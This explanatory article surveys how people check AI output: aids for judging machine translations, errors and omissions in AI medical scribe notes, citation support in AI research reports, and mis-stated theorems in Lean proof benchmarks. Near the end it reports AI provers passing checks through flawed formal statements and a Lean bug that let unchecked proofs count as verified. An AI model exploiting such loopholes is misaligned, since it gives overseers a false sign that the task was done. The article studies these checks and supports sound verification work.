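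The quality estimate was better for recognising good translations, so it reduced false alarms more than backtranslation did. It was also the only aid that significantly improved the physicians' overall score, which combined accuracy with confidence. Backtranslation was better for avoiding missed errors, which are more serious in an emergency department, but the physicians had more confidence in the quality estimate, rating it 2.6 out of 5 compared with 1.6 for backtranslation.

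Both the translations and the quality estimates came from systems that are now several years old, so the study is weak evidence of how often current systems make such errors. Even then, only 2% of the sentences that Google Translate put into Spanish and 8% of those it put into Chinese carried a risk of significant harm, according to earlier work that Mehandru and colleagues cite.

### Four aids compared

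In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared backtranslation with three other aids. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and excluded one who failed the attention checks. The participants imagined passing on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translations, they decided whether it was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person. Bilingual annotators judged ten of the translations good and ten bad. The errors were planted, and most of the bad translations changed or omitted part of the meaning.

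Each participant judged a translation alone and then again with one of these aids:

- **Error highlights:** a program marks suspicious words in the Spanish.
- **Written explanation:** a language model assesses the translation in one or two sentences.
- **Backtranslation:** the participant sees the Spanish translated back into English.
- **Question table:** a language model writes questions about the original and answers them twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation. Colours show whether the answers match.

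Without help, the participants accepted 73% of the good translations and 49% of the bad ones. With the aids, they did better:

| Aid | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with aid | Miss rate with aid | False alarm rate with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59% | 65% | 45% | 25% |
| Written explanation | 63% | 69% | 32% | 29% |
| Backtranslation | 60% | 72% | 38% | 20% |
| Question table | 66% | 77% | 31% | 15% |

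Every aid except the highlights significantly improved accuracy. The highlights marked words that the participants couldn't read. The question table had the best results, but the people who got it were already the most accurate without it. Backtranslation improved accuracy by about as much, and the difference between the two was not significant.

Participants were significantly better at recognising good translations than bad ones, except in the group given written explanations. Those explanations led participants to change a correct decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 7% for backtranslation and 8% for the question table. Participants still rated all three as equally helpful.

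Even with the question table, the best aid, people accepted 31% of the bad translations. Half of the translations in the study were bad, far more than a good system would produce. If 5% were bad, the share of bad translations among those people shared would be about 3.4% without help and about 1.9% with the table, but people using the table would also hold back 15% of the good translations. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to catch as the errors a translation system makes, which nobody has shown.

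A bilingual reader does not need long to do better. The bilingual annotators took a median of 30 minutes to label 40 translations, or 45 seconds each, and the participants spent about as long on each translation, counting both of their judgements. A proper check is harder to get mainly because the user has to find and pay somebody who reads both languages. Even the annotators agreed only moderately on the full set of 40, and Ki and colleagues kept the 20 on which they agreed most.

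### When bilingual readers miss errors

A dispute that began in 2018 shows how much bilingual readers can overlook. Hassan and colleagues reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. According to *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), the evidence for this claim came from bilingual crowd workers, who rated single sentences in random order.

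Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, tested whether the choice of raters had affected the result. They asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the same translations. The professionals ranked the human translations significantly higher than the machine translations, while the researchers' rankings showed no significant difference. With only five raters, the difference between the two groups could reflect individual differences as well as training.

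Showing sentences on their own also hid errors, even from professionals. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) reported an experiment in which professional translators, with an average of 13.7 years in the profession, compared the accuracy of machine and human translations. When they saw isolated sentences, they preferred the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the machine's version 37% of the time and the human one 52%, which was a significant difference.

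In one Chinese article, a machine translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who sees only the second sentence, without the Chinese, has little reason to object, since a python festival could exist. Anyone who reads both sentences can see that something is wrong, even without knowing Chinese. Reading the whole translation can therefore catch some adequacy errors with little effort, though it can't reveal a name that is wrong in the same way throughout.

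A bilingual member of Läubli's team also checked translations of 150 sentences for errors, without knowing who or what had produced them. The checker found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences, 81 of the human translator's, and 103 of a second human translation that had been heavily edited to make it more fluent. The edited translation left out words that carried meaning in 62 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine and 22 for the first translator. Professional raters also found it significantly less accurate than the first human translation. Editing can thus make a translation more convincing to people who read only English while making it less faithful to the source.

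The original claim of parity was premature, but translation systems have improved a great deal since then. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has annotators mark the errors in both human and machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report in *REBEAL* that a human translation ranked first for five of the six language pairs they could compare from 2022 and 2023, but that the best systems beat the human translations for all three pairs in 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the human-translated segments contained at least one marked error.

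These rankings depend on annotators who often disagree about what counts as an error. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured how much people agreed when they marked errors in the same translations from 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement about where the errors were was only 0.51, even though any overlap between two marked passages counted as a match. Agreement about omissions was 0.36. Agreement about which segments had no errors was 0.10, partly because the segments were long and people differ over small flaws.

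Some of this disagreement probably comes from errors that people overlook. In an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues (2025), annotators marked 0.5 errors per segment on their own and 1.6 when an AI system suggested possible errors. The suggestions may have led them to mark things that were not errors, but the difference is large enough that bilingual annotators working alone probably miss many errors.

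### Programs that judge translations

Developers mostly use automatic scores because people are too slow and expensive to rate every version of a system. Many scoring programs compare the output with a human translation of the same text, called the reference. Some also receive the source text, but it may have little influence on the score.

Gain and colleagues tested this with COMET, a widely used program of this kind. They took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated text. For German to English, the average score was 0.89 with the right texts, 0.85 with the wrong source and 0.43 with the wrong reference. A developer who relies on such a score is therefore mostly checking how closely a translation resembles the English reference.

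The reference translation may itself be wrong. Kim and colleagues planted errors in reference translations, such as changing an exhibited painter's name to Pablo Picasso. In about a quarter of cases, the two most robust scoring programs they tested scored the same translation higher against the altered reference than against the correct one.

Large language models can read both languages, so they could avoid the main weakness of a human judge who knows only one. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) evaluated Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, giving it the source and the translation but no reference translation. Its ratings correlated with those of native speakers at 0.73 or higher in all five languages tested, and above 0.86 in French and Indonesian. The typical correlation between two human annotators using the same method is 0.48.

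An AI judge can agree with people about how good a translation is overall and still miss an error that matters. When Almaghout and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models mark errors, the models' agreement with human annotators on omissions was between 0.06 and 0.30, compared with 0.36 between the humans. Stronger models were available by late 2026 and may do better. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that developers may also have tuned their translation systems to score well with AI judges. The organisers of WMT's 2025 competition gave human ratings precedence over automatic ones.

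Specialised texts remain difficult. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) describes how experts in ancient Greek assessed translations of the physician Galen by three commercial language models. In some passages, critical errors were common even when the translation was otherwise adequate. Word frequency in a large collection of texts helped predict where such errors were likely, so a program can flag those passages for an expert. Readers without Greek can also check claims about drugs, body parts or diseases against other scholarship, though they still can't compare the translation with Galen's words.

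## Summaries and notes checked against memory

Unlike most people who rely on a translation, people who ask for a summary usually could read the source, or heard it spoken. But they want to avoid going through it, and checking the summary against it would use up the time they hoped to save. So they compare the summary with what they remember or, if they never saw the source, with what sounds plausible.

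The best evidence on such checks comes from AI medical scribes, programs that listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor is supposed to read the draft, correct it and sign it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found errors of three kinds:

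- **Invention:** the consultation took place by telephone, but the note describes a physical examination.
- **Distortion:** the doctor allows up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gives half that dose.
- **Omission:** the doctor tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, and the note contains the advice but no diagnosis.

A doctor reviewing a note can see an invented or distorted statement, which may conflict with what she remembers. To notice an omission, she has to recall the missing fact without a prompt. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) therefore expect omissions to be the hardest errors for clinicians to find, especially if they review their notes after seeing several patients.

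Some inventions and distortions are also easy to miss. In Fox and colleagues' study, a patient said her pain had started yesterday, and one scribe wrote down a calendar date, which looks like careful record-keeping. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews describes a scribe that recorded a patient as a vegetarian after she said she could try to eat more meat for protein.

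### How much a good memory catches

Suppose a visit contains 20 relevant facts, the note drops 2 of them, and the clinician remembers 15. If the scribe's choice of what to drop has nothing to do with what she remembers, the chance that she remembers the first dropped fact is 15 in 20. Given that she does, the chance that she also remembers the second is 14 in 19. Therefore

chance of overlooking at least one omission = 1 − (15/20 × 14/19) ≈ 45%

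This is the best she can do from memory, because it assumes she reads attentively and notices whenever a fact she remembers is missing. If she remembers only 10 of the facts, the chance rises to 76%. If she remembers 15 but the note leaves out 5, the chance is 81%.

The assumption that forgetting and dropping are unrelated probably overstates the clinician's chance of noticing an omission. A program can easily leave out a remark that the patient makes in passing, and a person can easily forget it. If the two dropped facts are among the five she has forgotten, she will miss both however carefully she reads.

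*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the six cases involved, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were unimportant, which may be right. But it also suggests that physicians who check a draft will often not restore what it lacks, since they wouldn't have written it themselves. The drafts also contained one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

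### Physicians judging notes of their own visits

The University of California, Davis, tried out an AI scribe in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. Their main result is that 94.7% of the evaluated notes had no significant errors.

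"Significant" here means an error the physician rated 4 or 5 on a 0-to-5 scale of potential harm. Only 68% of the notes raised no concern. Omissions were the most common problem, found in 18% of notes, followed by invented content in 11.5% and real remarks that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. One of the omissions with the highest harm rating was a CT scan the clinician had discussed with the patient.

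The physicians judged notes of their own visits from memory, without a recording or transcript, and half of the evaluations took place more than 3.9 hours after the visit. The questionnaire asked whether the draft omitted anything the physician would have included in her own note. She could not report a fact she had forgotten, so the 18% is probably too low. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the delay could have affected the ratings, and suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare notes with transcripts.

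The scribe's vendor also measured how much the physicians edited the drafts, but it could supply individual figures for only 960 notes. In the median note they changed 9% of the words, and they left 15% of the notes exactly as drafted. The amount of editing varied widely by physician, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

Low editing rates could mean that the drafts were good or that the physicians barely read them. High rates are also hard to interpret, because a physician can rewrite half a note for style without checking any of it against the visit. Adding "allergic to aspirin" to a 450-word note changes less than 1% of it but may be the most important correction of the day. Taylor and colleagues propose using editing rates to detect changes in a physician's habits. The rates can show such changes, but they don't measure how many errors the physician catches.

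Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that physicians stay attentive after a run of good drafts. In Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), he asks whether he would be fully attentive to the fiftieth note if the last 49 had been perfect, and answers, "If I'm human, the answer is no." His university has no technical means of confirming that a physician has read a note before signing it.

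A physician who relies on memory also can't know that the last 49 notes were perfect, only that she noticed nothing wrong with them. Suppose 5.3% of notes contain a serious error, as in the Davis pilot, and she notices half of these errors. She then has a 27% chance of noticing nothing wrong in 49 notes (0.9735⁴⁹). If that happens, the notes she bases her trust on would contain 1.3 serious errors on average.

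### Notes compared with scripts and recordings

If reviewers miss errors when they check notes against memory, reviewers with a better reference should find more. Biro and colleagues, at the MedStar Health Research Institute, turned recordings of 11 real visits into scripts. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud to one of two commercial scribe products, then looked for errors in the draft note. They found errors in 31 of the 44 notes, 127 in total. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

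Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested five scribes on recordings of 14 simulated visits. Graders checked each note against a list of the visit's key facts that two experts had drawn up beforehand. On average, 26.3% of the key facts were missing or wrong, and about three quarters of the errors were omissions. The error rate was 46.1% for the one free product and averaged about 21% for the four paid ones. Two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin.

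Both studies seem to have found more errors than the Davis physicians did, but Fox and colleagues show that such comparisons prove little. They had an AI model list possible errors in 565 notes and set aside the errors it considered unimportant. Two AI reviewers, one of which was the same model, then checked each remaining error against the full transcript. The researchers told the reviewers to reject a proposed error whenever they could defend doing so, and the reviewers confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. The researchers then told one reviewer to keep any proposed error that a reasonable person would want corrected before signing the note. On a sample of 115 notes, the share with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%, although the notes and transcripts were the same.

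| Study | Reference | Notes with at least one error | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | The physician's memory | 32% | In 18% of notes |
| Biro and colleagues | A script the reviewer had just read aloud | 70% | 54% and 83% of errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | Experts' list of key facts | Not given | 76% of errors |
| Fox and colleagues, strict | Full transcript | 31% | In 15% of notes |
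| Fox and colleagues, lenient | Full transcript | 97% of a sample | 28% of errors |

Reviewers with better references don't consistently find errors in a larger share of notes. Strict reviewers with a full transcript found errors about as often as physicians who relied on memory, and found omissions slightly less often. The strict reviewers' figures are probably too low. Two clinicians examined 13 proposed errors that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, and judged all of them genuine.

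Several other differences could explain the results. The studies tested different products at different times, and all except the Davis pilot used recorded or scripted consultations instead of ordinary clinic visits. The Davis physicians were volunteers keen to try the scribe. They counted an omission only if they would have included the fact themselves, whereas Anderson and colleagues' graders counted anything missing from the experts' list. Fox and colleagues gave the scribes no patient record, so the scribes sometimes invented names, sexes and dates that a clinic's system might have supplied. Without those errors, the 31.3% falls to 24.8%. Fox's company also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells tools for evaluating AI.

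The share of notes with errors can also be much higher than the share of sentences with errors. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 50 doctors checked about 13,000 sentences from AI notes and found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences. If each sentence independently had that chance of error, 36% of notes with 30 sentences would contain at least one.

None of these studies had the same people judge the same notes first from memory and then with the recording, which would show directly how many errors people miss when they rely on memory. The case against checking notes from memory therefore rests mainly on the argument about recall, which is strong, but the scribe studies don't measure the size of the effect.

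Ratings of overall quality cannot replace counting errors. In a comparison led by the Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from recordings of each of five simulated visits. Some recordings were deliberately difficult, with accents, background noise or face masks. According to NEJM Clinician, six raters scored each note without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. The trade magazine RT reports that the human notes scored higher on all ten qualities, including accuracy and organisation. A smaller trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of notes and found that the AI notes scored higher overall and on thoroughness, but slightly lower on accuracy.

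Raters can also give high scores to notes that leave out facts. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes from six products good to excellent but found persistent omissions. A long, orderly note looks thorough, and a rater has to know the visit well to see what it lacks.

### Looking for omissions with the source at hand

People can check a summary better when they have access to the source, but still not quickly. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied AI summaries of novels. Paying people to read whole books would have been too expensive, so the researchers hired 14 people who had already read recently published novels for pleasure. These readers could search the full text, and they judged 3,158 claims from 130 summaries of 26 books.

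Each reader took about 11 hours to assess five summaries of one book, or more than two hours per summary, and each summary was about a page long. One reader could tell at once from memory whether a claim about a book's themes was true, but she struggled to find a passage that proved it, and that search was most of the work.

Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, did best of the five models. The readers rated 91% of its claims faithful, compared with about 70% for the weakest model. They faulted at least one claim in 125 of the 130 summaries. They also complained of important omissions in 52% to 85% of the summaries, depending on the model.

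Kim, Chang and colleagues then tested whether language models could replace the readers. The best automatic check gave Claude 3 Opus an entire book and asked it to judge one claim at a time. Its F1 score for finding unfaithful claims was 58.2 out of 100. F1 is high only if a checker flags most of the unfaithful claims and most of its flags are right.

Those models are now old, and newer ones are better at checking what a summary contains. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study of hospital-stay summaries in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements. But agreement, like overall accuracy, can be high even when the checker misses a large share of the errors, if most of the statements were correct.

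Finding what a summary leaves out remains much harder. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same team started with notes they had checked against transcripts and corrected. They made a damaged copy of each note by removing, adding or altering one fact. An AI judge read the transcript and scored both versions. The researchers recorded how often the damaged copy got the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%.

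Eight judge designs scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. Telling the judge to look for missing information made it flag more notes of every kind, including perfect ones. Fox and colleagues explain that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing in particular to check. A human reader who relies on memory has a similar problem.

The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note, instead of searching directly for what was missing. This method still missed most of the notes with an omission. One version caught 37% of them and raised false alarms on 6% of the good notes, while a more cautious version caught 25%, with false alarms on 3%.

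Both versions failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, as often happens in medical notes. Most of the judges came from one family of models and had little computing time for reasoning, so other models could do better. A judge from a second family was better at spotting omissions in single notes but showed the same gap between omissions and other errors.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, though only a quarter to a third of either kind. Reviewing a drafted reply is different from recalling a visit, so the result doesn't settle how well clinicians notice what is missing from their own notes.

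### The cost of a better check

A clinician could check a note thoroughly by comparing it with the recording or the transcript, but this takes longer than writing the note. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (Murray, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in Toronto in which nine physicians typed for an average of 5.5 minutes per visit without a scribe and 1.6 minutes with one. The visits in Anderson and colleagues' study lasted 13.4 minutes on average. At 150 spoken words a minute, the transcript of such a visit would have about 2,000 words and take eight minutes to read.

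The Toronto physicians spent 3.5 minutes on the note after each conversation when they used a scribe, compared with 2.6 minutes when they didn't, though the difference could be due to chance. Murray and colleagues did not measure how many errors the physicians caught in that time. The physicians could also jot down reminders during the visit, which would have given them something better than memory to check the draft against, but they spent an average of 1.7 seconds doing so.

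An older way of producing notes shows how much a recording helps. Doctors dictated, speech-recognition software produced a draft, a professional transcriptionist corrected it against the audio, and the doctor read and signed the result. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) counted the errors at each stage. In 75 discharge summaries, errors fell from 3,892 to 195 after the transcriptionists' corrections, and then to 163 after the doctors' review. In 83 office notes, they fell from 2,513 to 128 and then to 53.

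The transcriptionists therefore removed about 95% of the errors in both sets, while the doctors removed 16% of the remaining errors in the discharge summaries and 59% of those in the office notes. The comparison favors the transcriptionists because they went first and could correct the obvious mistakes. Most of the errors were also single words, and a missing word is often easier to notice than a missing fact because it leaves a gap in the sentence.

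Recordings also have gaps. A scribe that processes only audio cannot detect a patient's limp or hesitation, and it can record the result of a physical examination only if the doctor says it aloud. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a fact can be missing from a note because the scribe dropped it or because nobody said it. A reviewer with the transcript can find only the dropped facts, but the doctor may remember both kinds. This is another reason the physicians in Davis could report omissions as often as reviewers who had transcripts. A full check requires both the recording and the memory of someone who was there.

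Clinicians can improve on a general read-through with little extra effort by focusing on the parts of a note that scribes most often get wrong. Fox and colleagues suggest checking allergies and medicines, any examination the note describes, the diagnosis the doctor gave the patient, and tests or prescriptions that the note records as done when the doctor had only proposed them. Going through these items one by one also prompts the clinician's memory. It won't help with a fact outside the list, such as the patient's remark that she has been short of breath.

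If the doctor misses an omission during this review, it becomes harder to find once the note is signed. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, describe how other clinicians read the note, copy parts of it into later notes and summarise it in referrals, and how other AI systems may use it as input. If the note leaves out the patient's shortness of breath, the next doctor may never learn that anybody discussed it. She wasn't at the visit, so she can't check the note against her own memory and may treat it as the reference.

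## Cited sources and machine-checked proofs

Checking whether a cited web link opens, or whether a proof-checking program accepts a proof, is quick and leaves no room for opinion. Neither check settles everything the person relying on the output needs to know, though the proof check settles a very large part of it and the link check only a small part.

### Three questions about a citation

Suppose an AI research tool writes that a drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points and cites a clinical trial. A patient who wants to rely on this has three questions, each slower to answer than the one before:

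1. **Does the source exist?** Clicking the link takes a few seconds.
2. **Does it support the claim?** She has to find the passage, and may learn that the 12 points applied only to people over 70.
3. **Does it represent the evidence fairly?** Four larger trials may have found no effect. To find out, she has to search the medical literature, which is the job she gave to the AI.

*LLM's Verification Problem* classifies web search as easy to verify because anyone can click a link to see whether it is real. Clicking catches invented sources, such as those lawyers have cited in court filings, but it shows only whether a source exists.

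Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how much a click misses. They gave 14 language models a web search tool and a set of 130 research questions, and told the models to write reports with citations. A program then extracted each claim with its link and fetched the page. A language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. Results for five of the models show the pattern:

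| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim | Unsupported claims with an on-topic page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | at least 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | at least 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% | at least 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | at least 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | at least 79% |

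The last column is calculated from the two before it. For GPT-5.4, 52.3% of the claims lacked support, and at least 46% of all claims (93.7 − 47.7) lacked support but linked to a page on the right topic. A reader who checks only the page's topic would therefore miss at least 88% of the unsupported claims (46 / 52.3). Across the 11 commercial models, this minimum ranges from 63% to 88%.

The support figures may be somewhat too low. When in doubt, the judge counted a claim as unsupported, and the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have been meant for only some of them. The judge can also make mistakes, although Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate it. None of the 14 models is among the strongest available in December 2026.

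Onweller and colleagues found that AI models' citations got worse when the models did more research. When GPT-5.4 could use its tools at most twice per question, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims. When it could use them up to 150 times, the pages supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. At least 92% of the pages stayed on topic throughout, so a reader who judges by the number and relevance of the sources would see no sign of the decline.

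An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (2025), tested products that the public uses, including Perplexity and Bing Copilot. Three AI search engines had a citation accuracy of 40% to 68%. The audit also measured how often answers were one-sided, which bears on the third question. For the products' "deep research" modes, which search longer and write full reports, the rate was between 54.7% and 94.8%. One-sidedness is only a rough sign of unfairness, since the evidence on some questions does favor one side. But a reader who checks every citation in a one-sided answer may find them all accurate and still not learn what the answer left out.

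A claim can also be true when its citation doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims had support from a different page cited in the same answer, or from a search result that the answer never cited. In ChatGPT's answers, claims that rested on uncited search results scored 3.33 for factuality, and claims supported by their own citations scored 3.47. But a reader can't tell a true claim with the wrong link from a false one without doing her own search.

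If the tool points to the exact passage it relied on, the second question takes less time to answer, but the third takes as long as before. Onweller and colleagues mention a citation feature from Anthropic that points to passages in documents a developer supplies. In a report with 40 cited claims, finding the passages might take two hours, at three minutes each, while reading 40 marked passages might take 20 minutes.

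### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can ask for a proof that a computer can check, which is much stronger evidence than a marked passage. In an ordinary paper, the author skips steps that an expert reader can fill in, and any of them may contain an error. In Lean, a widely used programming language and proof checker, the author writes the definitions, theorem and proof as formal code. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks whether every step follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. If every step does, the theorem follows too, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

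Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel can establish that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

Reading a formal statement in Lean takes care, because familiar symbols can have unfamiliar meanings. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number. Lean therefore returns 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative, so 2 − 3 = 0. By similar conventions, 2 ÷ 0 and the square root of −1 are also 0.

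Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used truncated subtraction to build a misleading theorem on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For even numbers n from 6 upwards, a faithful formal version would require primes p and q with

p + q = n

Karazoupis in effect required only that

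(p + q) − n = 0

The two lines mean the same thing in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, p = 3 and q = 3 satisfy the second line for every n, because Lean evaluates 6 − 20 and 6 − 1,000 as 0. The proof is trivial, and all six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran accepted it. That result was correct. The theorem is true, but it only means that for every even number from 6 upwards there are two primes whose sum is no larger than that number. Of the 999,998 even numbers he tested, 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

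### Mis-stated problems and how people caught them

The same slip happens by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 problems for testing AI provers. The problem concerns two sets of numbers. M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, so it starts 2, 5, 10, 17. N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. The task is to prove that N contains everything in M and more. The formal version uses natural numbers, which changes N:

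| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5, ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5, Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of M plus the number 1. In the formal version, N is missing the number 2, so the statement is false and no prover can prove it. Lean would accept a proof of the reverse, that M contains everything in N and more.

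Other misstatements make a problem too easy. One problem in an early version of the benchmark CombiBench concerned an infinite repeating word. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of the word. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting any word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counted as a period. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, which meant that any conclusion could be proved from them.

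Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such traps and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks. The programs raised 4,833 warnings and proved that something was wrong in 398 cases. Half of those cases came from one benchmark whose files contained extra axioms, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything. The totals don't give an error rate, because several of the 13 versions repeat the same problems. The researchers also corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of them before the corrections. Afterward, one solved three and the other solved two.

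The best evidence on how people catch mis-statements comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Google DeepMind researchers and outside volunteers maintain the collection and have fixed 291 mis-stated problems. In 48% of these, the formaliser had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 35% came from misunderstanding how Lean represents operations such as subtraction. Only 16 of the errors were in the source itself.

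Every contribution needs approval from reviewers who know both Lean and the subject. Contributors also prove small test statements about each new definition. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required an odd coefficient for every power of x, including powers higher than any in the polynomial. Lean gives those powers a coefficient of 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified. Testing a simple example such as x + 1 exposes the error. The maintainers also have AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements. When one succeeds, a person inspects the result and usually finds that the statement was wrong.

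This process still lets errors through. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove, so the check would have rejected any solution. The other three were weaker than intended, so a proof could have passed without solving the original problem.

Experts can disagree about whether an AI's proof exploited a flaw in the formal statement of a problem. An AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle exploited a version weaker than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement contained an unintended extra assumption but that the proof did not use it.

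### The proofs of autumn 2026

Until recently, few mathematicians used proof checkers because writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" (*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026). Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed because he wanted to be sure of one of his own proofs. It took a large team from December 2020 to July 2022 to finish the project.

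In September 2026 OpenAI's models settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The two projects covered different mathematics, so the times are not a fair measure of speed, but the labour that kept formal proofs rare is clearly a smaller obstacle now.

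The statement deserves as much attention as the time. It was already in the Formal Conjectures collection when OpenAI took it, and OpenAI changed only technical details such as notation, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. The reader still has to notice that it concerns a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it, which is one of the versions the official prize problem allows.

An August release from OpenAI shows how much a formal proof can cut down on reading. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, someone checking whether the theorems are stated correctly has to read 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. They also have to read the definitions behind those statements, so the real saving is smaller, though still large.

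In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much bigger release. It contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three papers over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. We would expect this if Lean catches such errors, but three papers chosen at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time (0.55³).

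The guide warns readers to test AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and notes that in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically for the October release. *Formal Conjectures* describes the usual tests. The proof may use only Lean's standard axioms, and it may not contain `sorry`, a keyword that tells Lean to accept a missing proof for now. A separate program confirms that the prover has not altered the definitions. These tests are mechanical and take little effort, unlike reading the statement.

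Lean can also have bugs. In versions before 4.20.0, one command could make Lean report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three supposed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. Xena mentions a more recent bug in the kernel. Some tools now run the same proof through several independently written kernels, which makes it unlikely that one bug will let a false theorem through.

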